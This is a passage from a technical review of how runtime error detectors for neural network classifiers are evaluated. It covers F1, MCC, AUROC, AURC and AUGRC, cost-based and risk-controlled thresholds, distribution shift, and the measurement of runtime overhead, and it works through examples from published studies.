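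The paper's tables also disagree on the number of alarms. For PD1, one table lists 43 outputs that DeepInfer judged incorrect and 2 that it judged uncertain, which makes 45 alarms because Ahmed and colleagues counted "uncertain" as incorrect. The table with the recall and F1 figures has only 2 alarms for the same model. If there were 45 alarms, at least 11 were false, because the model made only 34 errors, and the recall could be at most 108/119, or 0.91, instead of 0.99. The two tables give the same number of alarms for only 11 of the 29 models. These include all nine German Credit models, so the GC1 example doesn't depend on which table is correct.

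The accuracy column is also hard to reconcile with the counts. It lists 81.10% for BM1, but the model was right on 1,072 of 2,116 test inputs, or 51%. All calculations here use the counts.

Correct outputs can still be a legitimate choice of positive class. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to tell users when they can trust a prediction, and they describe the metrics as measuring how well DeepInfer identifies a network's correct predictions. For that purpose, it is reasonable to measure how many correct predictions the detector accepts. Precision is then the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is useful to users but should be compared with the classifier's own accuracy. On PD1, 78.1% of the outputs DeepInfer accepted were correct, compared with 77.8% of all outputs, so a user who trusted only the accepted predictions would have gained almost nothing.

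The stated purpose doesn't settle the matter, though, because Ahmed and colleagues also aimed to compare how well DeepInfer and SelfChecker predict misclassifications. Their table seems to use a different positive class for each tool. On GC4, it lists 2 true positives and 198 true negatives for SelfChecker. Since GC4 made only two errors, errors must be the positive class for SelfChecker, which caught both without a false alarm. On GC5, SelfChecker raised no alarms, missed both errors and got an F1 of 0. DeepInfer also missed both errors and raised five false alarms, but got an F1 of 0.98.

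SelfChecker appears to have flagged nothing on 15 of the 24 models for which it produced results. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it can't handle networks that end in a single output, as many of these did. This limitation is real, but the scoring exaggerated it by giving SelfChecker a recall of 0 when it flagged nothing and DeepInfer a recall of 1 when it did the same. Readers can't fully correct the comparison, because in several of the remaining rows SelfChecker's counts don't match the listed numbers of right and wrong outputs under either convention.

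*Probing Network Decisions* (2025) also counts correct predictions as positive, but one of its main measures is FPR95, the share of errors that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correct outputs. Lower is better, and a detector that can't tell errors from correct outputs scores about 95%, so its failure is easy to see.

### How the error rate changes precision and F1

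Counting errors as positive removes the reward for silence, but F1 still depends on how often the classifier is wrong. SelfChecker's original evaluation is useful here because Xiao and colleagues counted errors as positive and published recall, false alarm rates and classifier accuracies. They used four image datasets (the handwritten digits of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes) and three network designs, in ten combinations. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. The averages over the ten combinations were:

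| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.8% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.3% |

SelfChecker and Dissector caught nearly the same share of errors, so SelfChecker's lead in F1 comes from raising fewer false alarms. SelfChecker still missed about four in ten errors.

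A false alarm rate of 2% sounds negligible, but it applies to all the correct outputs, and a good classifier produces a great many of those. If r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and e is the error rate, then

precision = re / (re + f(1 − e))

As an illustration, take SelfChecker's average rates (60.56% and 2.04%) and apply them to 10,000 inputs at three error rates. The highest and lowest are the real error rates of one network design, ConvNet, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST:

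| | e = 19.55% | e = 5% | e = 0.64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,955 | 500 | 64 |
| Errors caught | 1,184 | 303 | 39 |
| False alarms | 164 | 194 | 203 |
| Precision | 88% | 61% | 16% |
| F1, errors positive | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| F1, correct outputs positive | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| The same F1 for a silent detector | 0.892 | 0.974 | 0.997 |

The detector is equally good at telling errors from correct outputs in all three columns. But as errors become rarer, its precision falls from 88% to 16%, and its F1 with errors as positive drops by about two thirds. Below an error rate of about 3.3%, most alarms are false. With correct outputs as positive, F1 instead rises towards 1 as errors become rarer. At the lowest error rate, this F1 is even higher for the silent detector than for one that catches 60% of errors.

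These figures don't predict results on a particular dataset, because the two rates are averages and the actual rates varied across datasets. On MNIST, SelfChecker's false alarm rate with ConvNet was 0.23%, about a ninth of the average. Its recall there was 62.50% and its F1 was 62.99%, well above the 0.25 in the illustration. Errors may be easier to detect on datasets that are easier to classify.

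However, the same effect appears in the measured results. SelfOracle caught 18.75% of ConvNet's errors on MNIST, with a false alarm rate of 4.39%. It did worse on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20, where its recall was 11.25% and its false alarm rate was 7.64%. Yet its F1 was almost four times as high there, at 17.49% against 4.69%, because ResNet-20 got 30% of the CIFAR-100 images wrong.

When errors are rare, even a sensitive detector can also have a low F1. Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car, and counted abnormal steering angles as errors. SelfChecker caught 201 of the 203 errors, a recall of 99%, but its F1 was 49.88%. These figures imply about 400 false alarms, or two for every error it caught.

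One way to compare F1 figures from different datasets is to recalculate them for the same error rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper about finding interpretable features in language models, gives a formula for this "calibrated F1". In the notation used here, for a chosen error rate e₀,

calibrated F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − e₀) / e₀)

Setting e₀ to 10% changes the order of SelfChecker's results:

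| Network and dataset | Actual error rate | Published F1 | F1 at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 33.21% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16, MNIST | 1.13% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 19.55% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ConvNet, MNIST | 0.64% | 0.63 | 0.76 |

SelfChecker's highest published F1 was on CIFAR-100, but much of its apparent advantage there came from the classifier being wrong a third of the time. When F1 is recalculated at a common error rate, both MNIST results are better than the CIFAR-100 result. The recalculation is fairer than comparing the published F1 scores, but it assumes that recall and the false alarm rate wouldn't change with the error rate, so it can't show how SelfChecker would perform if VGG-16 became more accurate.

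### What MCC repairs, and what to report with it

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids the problem with the positive class because its value is the same whichever class is positive. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when the results are good in all four cells of the confusion matrix. DeepInfer has an F1 of 0.98 on GC5 but an MCC of −0.02, and an F1 of 0.87 on PD1 but an MCC of 0.08. Rows where the detector flags nothing get an MCC of 0 by convention, which is sensible.

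But MCC still depends on the error rate. In the illustration with SelfChecker's average rates, MCC is 0.68 at an error rate of 19.55%, 0.59 at 5% and 0.30 at 0.64%, although the detector's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) found the same pattern by calculating the usual scores for 9,261 combinations of recall, false alarm rate and share of positive cases. MCC was lower when positives were very rare or very common, while F1 rose steadily as they became more common. A detector with an MCC of 0.3 on a highly accurate classifier may therefore be as capable as one with an MCC of 0.6 on a poor classifier.

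A single MCC figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes more often. The invented detector that caught 60 of 100 errors with 30 false alarms has an MCC of 0.59. On the same 1,000 outputs, a detector that caught 90 errors with 105 false alarms would have the same MCC. But the first misses 40 errors and the second misses 10, a large difference if a missed error could injure someone.

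A study should report at least the number of correct and wrong outputs in the test, the share of errors that raised an alarm, and the share of correct outputs that did. Readers can calculate the other measures from these. Xiao and colleagues gave ConvNet's accuracy on MNIST as 99.36% of 10,000 images, so there were 64 errors. SelfChecker's recall of 62.50% means it caught 40 and missed 24, and its false alarm rate of 0.23% means about 23 false alarms. Readers can't calculate these counts from DeepInfer's headline figures. Even for a single model, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84 with correct outputs as positive would fit any number of caught errors, including none. The raw counts also show when a result depends on very few errors, as on German Credit, where one extra detection changes recall by 50 percentage points.

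The results are easier to judge alongside the score of a detector that always or never raises an alarm on the same test. It also helps to report precision at the error rate expected in use, which is often very different from the rate in the test. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves in the ocean. The same arithmetic applies to error detectors, with "is wrong" in place of "contains a wave". Half the images in the original test set contained waves, but only about one in 20 does in practice. The service's earlier model had a precision of 0.794 in the balanced test and 0.192 in operation, so about four in five of its detections in operation were false.

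They now recommend reporting precision on a balanced test, on a test with the expected share of positives, and after deployment. At the same threshold, their improved model's precision was 0.996 on the first test and 0.927 on the second, a drop that the precision formula predicts almost exactly. After deployment, precision was 0.794 and recall was 0.669, below the team's minimum of 0.80. Adjusting for the share of positives had accounted for one source of error, but the model was also worse at telling waves from other images in the live data, and recalculating the test results could not have revealed this.

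## Which scores suit a benchmark, and which suit a deployment decision?

Recall, precision, F1 and MCC describe a detector at one threshold, so they suit a deployment decision, where the operator has to pick a threshold anyway. A researcher comparing detectors for users with different needs has no single threshold that fits them all, so most benchmarks score how well a detector orders outputs from most to least trustworthy. Several such scores are in use, and the choice of score can change which of two detectors comes out ahead.

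### Scoring the order of the outputs

AUROC is the probability that a random correct output gets a higher confidence score than a random error, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives AUROC its name. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate or on which class counts as positive.

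The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on both the detector's ranking of the outputs and the classifier's error rate, e. With errors as the positive class, a common way to calculate it is to go through the outputs from least to most confident, record the precision at each error, and average these values. A random ordering scores about e.

The false alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set so that 95% of errors raise one.

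Three more scores come from selective classification. All measure the errors let through as the system accepts more outputs, so lower is better. AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Excess AURC (e-AURC) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are both misclassified and accepted.

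Take ten outputs of one classifier, three of them wrong, and two invented detectors that order them from most to least confident as follows (✗ marks an error):

| Detector | Order |
|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ |

Seven correct outputs and three errors form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Detector A ranks one correct output above its most confident error and all seven above each of the other two errors. It therefore ranks 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 15/21, or 0.714. Detector B ranks 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.667.

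AURC requires the selective risk at each level of coverage:

| Outputs accepted | A: errors among them | A: selective risk | B: errors among them | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
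| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 3 | 0.300 |
| Average | | 0.224 | | 0.166 |

AUGRC uses the same error counts but always divides them by ten, the total number of outputs. The plain averages are 0.120 for A and 0.130 for B. Ten points are a coarse stand-in for a curve, and the usual trapezoid rule, which starts the curve at zero, gives 0.105 and 0.115. (The plain average is always e/(2N) higher for N outputs, so the choice doesn't affect the comparison.)

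The detectors have now swapped places, and the other scores don't settle the matter:

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.667 | A |
| AUPR, errors positive | 0.78 | 0.44 | A |
| AUPR, correct outputs positive | 0.83 | 0.89 | B |
| False alarm rate at 95% recall | 86% | 43% | B |
| Errors accepted when 95% of correct outputs are | 33% | 100% | A |
| AURC | 0.224 | 0.166 | B |
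| e-AURC | 0.159 | 0.101 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.105 | 0.115 | A |

Papers use "FPR95" for both of the 95% measures, depending on which class they count as positive, and the two versions favor different detectors here. AUPR also depends on which class is positive. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), for example, counts ordinary inputs as positive in its out-of-distribution tests, so its AUPR rewards ranking mostly ordinary inputs at the top rather than concentrating out-of-distribution inputs at the bottom.

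### What AUGRC combines

AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC and the error rate. Averaging over all levels of coverage is the same as using the confidence score of a randomly chosen output as the threshold. AUGRC is therefore the probability that, when two outputs are drawn at random, the second is an error and has a higher score than the first. This can happen in two ways:

1. Both outputs are errors, which has probability e². The second has the higher score half the time, which contributes e²/2.
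2. Only the second output is an error, which has probability e(1 − e). The error has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC, which contributes e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

Adding these gives

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

For detector A, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6/21 + 0.045 = 0.105, as before. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that a random pair consists of two errors, or of an error ranked above a correct output. That chance is exactly twice the AUGRC.)

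Even a perfect detector has an AUGRC of e²/2, where e is the classifier's error rate, because when the system accepts every prediction, it accepts all the errors too, however well the detector ranks them. A detector with no information scores e/2. Better accuracy and better ranking both lower the score. With an error rate of 8% and an AUROC of 0.90, AUGRC is 0.0106. Raising AUROC to 0.95 lowers it to 0.0069, while halving the error rate to 4% lowers it further, to 0.0046.

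AUGRC adds information to AUROC only when the classifiers differ. If several detectors check the same fixed classifier, e is the same for all of them, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, reported only AUROC for this reason, and its results matched the formula to within 0.00001.

### When a method changes the classifier

Comparing AUROC can be misleading when a detector requires retraining the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and its detector has an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method makes the classifier fail on 50 more images, but the detector ranks all of these as the most likely errors. If the original errors are as hard to detect as before, AUROC rises to 0.90, the average of 0.80 for the old errors and 1 for the new ones, even though the classifier makes twice as many mistakes.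 AUGRC, for which lower is better, worsens from 0.011 to 0.014.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, compare this to measuring two systems on two different datasets, since one AUROC may be higher only because its errors were easier to find. Their results on CIFAR-10 also show how much AUROC leaves out. All three networks below use the highest class probability (MSP) as the confidence score, and the last column comes from the formula above:

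| Network | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7.4% | 0.922 | 0.0092 | 0.0081 |
| VGG19 | 6.1% | 0.921 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| RepVGG | 4.7% | 0.922 | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |

AUROC is nearly the same for all three, but a RepVGG user would see about a third fewer errors than a ResNet20 user.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because of this problem. They argued that a benchmark should use a single score that rewards a system both for making fewer errors and for catching more of the errors it makes, since either reduces undetected errors. AURC always starts from the same images, whereas each method that alters the classifier in effect creates its own test set for AUROC.

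### The dispute over AURC

Traub and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind that recommendation, agree that one score should cover accuracy and ranking but argue that AURC combines them badly. They require a score to improve whenever either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this requirement in the ten-output example, where A and B are equally accurate and A has the better AUROC but the worse AURC.

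The reason is that AURC heavily weights errors near the top of the ordering. With N outputs, an error at rank t adds (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)/N to AURC, but only (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. (The paper's appendix prints N − t − 1, which would give an error at rank N a negative weight.) Among 10,000 outputs, AURC counts an error in the most confident output about 14 times as heavily as one in the middle of the ordering, while AUGRC counts it twice as heavily.

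This affected a comparison of two systems on CIFAR-10. One took its confidence from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, and the other used entropy with Monte Carlo dropout. The DeepGamblers system had higher accuracy and better ranking, yet the other had the better AURC. The DeepGamblers system scored worse because of a few confident errors among its 446, and the four most confident caused the first four peaks in its selective risk curve. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

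Whether the heavy weight is a flaw depends on what the average should describe. Someone who accepts only the four most confident outputs in the example gets one error from A and none from B, so they should prefer B. But AURC weights the risk at 10% coverage the same as the risk at 100%, even though a tenth as many outputs are accepted at 10%. AUGRC counts undetected errors per input processed, which is closer to what a benchmark for unknown users should measure. The e-AURC has the same problem as AURC, because it subtracts a constant without changing the weights.

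e-AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, although it was designed to remove that effect. On a large test set with error rate e, a perfect ordering has an AURC of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), and a random ordering has an AURC of e. A detector with no information therefore has an e-AURC, the difference between the two, of 0.25 at an error rate of 30% but 0.05 at an error rate of 5%.

Estienne and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to AUGRC. All these scores depend only on the order of the outputs, so a detector can be wildly overconfident without getting a worse score. On CIFAR-100, they rescaled a VGG19 network's probabilities to match its accuracy more closely. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.7 to 4.4 percentage points, but AURC got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092. Overconfidence matters a great deal to a user who reads 0.95 as a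 5% chance of error, but not to one who sets the threshold by trial on labelled data.

### What recent papers report

AURC is still the usual choice. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) calls it the foremost measure for selective classifiers. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports, as its main result, an improvement of more than 5% in AURC on CIFAR-100, but its abstract does not separate the gain from accuracy from the gain from ranking.

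Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, rescale AURC so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Their classifier, which identifies molecules from mass spectra, was right on its first guess only 13% of the time, so its error rate would have dominated the raw AURC. On the new scale, MSP scored 0.366 and the best alternative, which needs five networks, scored 0.347. Rescaling makes results easier to read but, according to Traub and colleagues, still gives too much weight to confident errors.

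Papers also calculate AURC in different ways:

- *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the trapezoid rule from a coverage of 1/n upwards and divides by the width of that range. Detector A's AURC would be 0.232 by this rule instead of 0.224. The same paper warns that combining five test folds into one curve gives a different value from averaging five separate AURCs.
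- *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) calculated AURC over the whole curve and again only up to 73.7% coverage, because an earlier paper hadn't made clear which it used. One of that paper's favorable comparisons held only on the shortened curve.
- *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that the curve can be incomplete near zero coverage, where the selective risk rests on very few outputs. AURC gives that part its heaviest weights.

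Published AURC values are comparable only if the papers used the same formula and test set. If a benchmark lists accuracy and AUROC for each system, readers can calculate AUGRC themselves and see whether a gain came from the classifier or the detector.

An average over thresholds cannot show which detector is better at the threshold a user needs. A user who can review only the two least trusted of the ten outputs above would catch two errors with A and none with B, but one who can review six would catch two with A and all three with B. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a real case in which one score had the higher AUROC but the other was 8.2 percentage points ahead at the study's chosen operating point, though that lead could have been due to chance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which a method was better at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%.

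### Putting a price on errors and alarms

A deployment decision can use the consequences directly. If a missed error costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false, then a detector with recall r and false alarm rate f has an expected cost per input of

C_miss × e(1 − r) + C_false × (1 − e)f

This formula separates the two invented detectors that shared an MCC of 0.59 on 1,000 outputs with 100 errors. With the cost of a false alarm set to 1, their total costs are:

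| Detector | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 430 |
| Catches 90 | 10 | 105 | 125 | 205 |
| Never raises an alarm | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Always raises an alarm | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The more sensitive detector is the better choice if a miss costs more than 2.5 false alarms. The choice also depends on the classifier's error rate. If that rate fell to 1% while recall and false alarm rates stayed the same, and a miss cost 10 and a false alarm 1, the total cost would be 73 with the detector that caught 60% of errors and 125.5 with the one that caught 90%. The total without a detector would be 100, so the more sensitive detector would be worse than none.

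If a person checks every alarm, correct alarms cost time as well. Estienne and colleagues use a formula for this situation that goes back to Chow's work in 1957, in which every rejected output costs the same amount γ:

expected cost = selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage)

If an accepted error costs 1 and a review costs γ, the best policy is to reject an output when its probability of being wrong exceeds γ. When a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 10%, and there is no need to search for it. But this only works if the probabilities are accurate. An overconfident classifier will report an error probability below 10% for many outputs whose true error probability is higher.

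Estienne and colleagues propose ECUAS, a score that averages this cost over all possible values of γ, with weights controlled by a parameter n. They recommend n = 0 when errors have severe consequences. In a problem with very many classes, a correct answer with confidence q then has a cost of 1 − q, and a wrong one has a cost of 1 − q − ln(1 − q), which is 2.4 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. For the VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, rescaling the probabilities cut this cost from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the result of a system that uses only the class frequencies, while AURC showed no benefit from the rescaling. Estienne and colleagues note that ECUAS may not suit users who set their threshold on data and don't need the scores to be probabilities.

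### From outputs to consequences

Even a well-chosen weight for each error assumes that each output has its own separate consequence. The general definitions of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost compare whole systems, so they don't need this assumption. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the detector than without it. Residual hazard is how much safer the system would be with a perfect classifier than it is with the detector. Availability cost is how much of its task the system fails to complete because of the detector.

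Guerin and colleagues compared frame-by-frame scores with driving outcomes in a simulator. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car whose camera images contained faults such as smoke or sun flare, and any alarm stopped the car and ended the run. The detector caught 76% of the frames with errors and, measured frame by frame, reduced availability by only 6.5%. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its running time because a single false alarm eliminated all the frames after it. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, a car would have about an 11% chance of getting through 220 frames without a false alarm, if the frames were independent.

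False alarms can also be dangerous. In another test, a detector checked possible landing areas for a drone in an emergency. If it rejected all of them, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when each wrongly chosen area counted as an error. It fell to 0.108 when the score was the safety of the final landing spot, because rejecting a good area could leave the drone with only worse ones.

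Safety gain, like F1, needs to be compared with chance. For one detector on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness, Guerin and colleagues reported a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The detector therefore caught 22.8% of errors and raised an alarm on 22.8% of correct outputs, which is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

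### Choosing a threshold

Many studies choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on validation data. This choice implicitly sets how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. The best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so a detector that can reach 0.60 raises an alarm at an error probability of 30%, which is right when a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For a better detector that reaches 0.90, the threshold is 45%, which is right when a miss is 1.2 times as bad. The relative weight given to a miss therefore changes with the detector's quality, but it should be based on the consequences of an error.

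A target recall is easier to justify to a safety engineer, but it doesn't limit the number of false alarms, and validation sets often contain too few errors to estimate recall precisely. If a threshold catches 19 of 20 validation errors, its measured recall is 95%, but the data are compatible with a true recall as low as 78% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

An operator can also limit selective risk, for instance by requiring that at most 5% of accepted outputs be wrong. A threshold that just meets this limit on validation data may exceed it in deployment, because the measured risk varies from sample to sample and searching for the threshold tends to select ones whose measured risk is low by chance. Methods with a guarantee calculate an upper bound on the true risk at each candidate threshold, correct for the number of candidates, and choose the threshold that accepts the most outputs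 while keeping the bound within the limit. Jürgens and colleagues used such a method with a failure probability of 0.1%, which is the allowed chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) examines what it takes in practice to guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted predictions. Its ResNet-18 network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The study combined five confidence scores, 21 candidate thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes (250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images), which made 315 rules. For each rule, it computed a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the number of errors among the accepted calibration images. All 315 bounds had to hold together with 95% confidence.

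If a rule accepts m calibration images without a single error, its bound U satisfies (1 − U)^m = δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For one rule with δ = 5%, a 5% limit requires 59 accepted images without an error. Sharing the 5% among 315 rules raises this to 171, so a small calibration set leads to very cautious thresholds. The results below are for entropy, with recall and the false alarm rate calculated from the published counts:

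| Risk limit | Calibration images | Coverage | Errors accepted | Observed risk | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 70.8% | 46 | 0.65% | 93.5% | 24.3% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 84.8% | 174 | 2.05% | 75.4% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 94.0% | 418 | 4.45% | 41.0% | 3.4% |

The observed risk was well below the 10% limit every time because the guarantee requires a safety margin. The limit was also easy to meet, since accepting every output would have given a risk of 7.08%.

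A risk limit does not reflect how harmful false alarms are. If a missed error counts as much as ten false alarms, the two rules with a 5% limit are about equally good, with weighted totals of 2,714 and 2,724 for missed errors and false alarms combined. If a missed error counts as much as only three, the rule based on 250 images has a total of 2,392, which is worse than the 2,124 with no detector.

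Gogulapati mainly tested whether adding a feature distance to MSP and entropy would help, and it didn't. AUROC was 0.923 for entropy and 0.881 for the combination of all three. With 250 calibration images, no threshold for the combination met the 5% limit. With 1,000, the combination accepted 80.6% of the test images, compared with 84.8% for entropy. But the gap depended heavily on the threshold. At 50% coverage, entropy let through 8 errors and the combination 34, while at 90% coverage they let through 281 and 286. The combination's AURC was 58% higher than entropy's, but its AUGRC, calculated with the formula above, was 36% higher, because AURC puts more weight on confident errors. The study used one network, one dataset and a simple distance measure, so its result is only weak evidence about distances in general.

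### Thresholds when the data change

*ShiftGuard* does not test thresholds under distribution shift, despite its name. Gogulapati acknowledges this and limits the guarantee to new images from the same population as the calibration images. Other studies from 2026 examined what happens when that condition fails, and found that the outcome depended on how the data changed and how much margin the threshold had left.

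*CARE* (2026) sets thresholds for detecting omissions in medical summaries, with a limit of 15%. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the limit, and the other reached 15.5%. The thresholds were cautious enough to leave a margin for most of the shift between datasets. But the limit was no longer guaranteed, and the thresholds were inefficient on the new data, so *CARE* recommends recalibrating.

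*ShadowTransfer* (2026) took models that find shadows in overhead images and tested them on cities missing from their training data. In 59 of 63 cases, some confidence threshold brought the error rate among accepted pixels back to the level of a model trained on that city. All four exceptions were in Phoenix, the city least like the others. These results don't show how to choose the threshold for a new city, and checking a choice requires labels from that city.

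Some shifts are much harder to repair. *Available Guardrails* (2026) used a dataset of user requests, some outside the topics the system can handle. When the share of such requests rose from 6.25% in the original evaluation to 30%, the old threshold's precision (here the share of accepted outputs that are right) fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to exactly match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but coverage dropped to 0.455. Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same and only the correct answers change. With 5% of answers changed, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 0.913, but coverage fell by about half. With 10% changed, recalibration rejected everything.

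*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) calculates two thresholds in advance, one on ordinary data and one on shifted data, and switches to the stricter one when a monitor detects a change in the inputs. It also tests candidate thresholds from strict to permissive and stops at the first failure, which avoids the heavy correction that *ShiftGuard* needed for its 315 rules. Switching can only make the system more cautious, but it depends on detecting the change in time. In the tests of *Available Guardrails*, when 2.5% of the correct answers changed, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and by then the system had already served the affected users.

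## How should runtime overhead be measured and weighed against detection?

The cost formulas in the previous section account for missed errors and false alarms but assume the detector adds no overhead. That is nearly true for some detectors, but others take far longer to run than the classifier they check. The published figures are hard to compare, and many papers give none. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) warn in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that monitors of a network's inner layers often need a lot of computation, but their overview table of 16 monitoring methods has no column for time or memory.

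### Offline cost, delay, throughput and memory

Developers pay the offline cost before deployment, and again whenever they retrain the classifier. Everything else recurs in use.

Latency is the time between an input's arrival and the detector's verdict. Throughput is the number of inputs the detector can check per second. Throughput can't be calculated from latency alone, because programs often process inputs in batches. Suppose a detector takes 5 ms per call, regardless of batch size, plus 0.1 ms per input. A single input then takes 5.1 ms. A batch of 100 takes 15 ms, which is only 0.15 ms per input, but each verdict still takes the full 15 ms, or longer if the system first has to collect 100 inputs. The 0.15 ms figure is the relevant one for labeling a photo archive overnight, while a car that handles one camera frame at a time has a delay of 5.1 ms per frame.

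A detector needs memory both for the values it stores permanently and for its calculations. *EFFECT* (Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) counted only the stored values when comparing ways to recognize abnormal inputs from the inner layers of two small image networks. For one network, comparing an input with class averages required as few as 2,096 stored numbers. A nearest-neighbor search over full-size layer outputs required 2.7 billion, or about 11 GB at four bytes each, even though it kept only 1% of the training samples.

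Pinconschi and colleagues instead recorded the peak memory of the whole running program, sampled every 200 milliseconds. This shows how much memory a machine needs, but it includes the memory used by software libraries and test data as well as the detector, and it can miss a brief peak between samples.

### What a sound timing controls

The first inputs to a newly started program run slowly because the software still has to reserve memory, load code onto the graphics processor (GPU) and sometimes compile it. A benchmark should therefore run some warm-up inputs before it starts the timer. It should also wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, since the main program can move on while the GPU is still calculating. For a system with a deadline, the benchmark should report a high percentile of the delay, such as the 99th, as well as the average.

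Hardware and software can matter as much as the method. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, timed three detectors of unfamiliar images, all attached to the same type of small network:

| Detector | Library | Classifier, per image | Detector, per image | Detector ÷ classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | Keras | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 32 |
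| Outside-the-box | TensorFlow | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 25 |
| ODIN | PyTorch | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 35 |

Relative to the classifier's runtime, ODIN was slightly the slowest of the three detectors. It ran nine times as fast as ALOOC, but the classifier also ran ten times as fast in ODIN's setup, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to the different libraries. Dividing by the classifier's runtime doesn't fully correct for this, because a library may speed up some calculations more than others. A fair test would run all the detectors in the same library.

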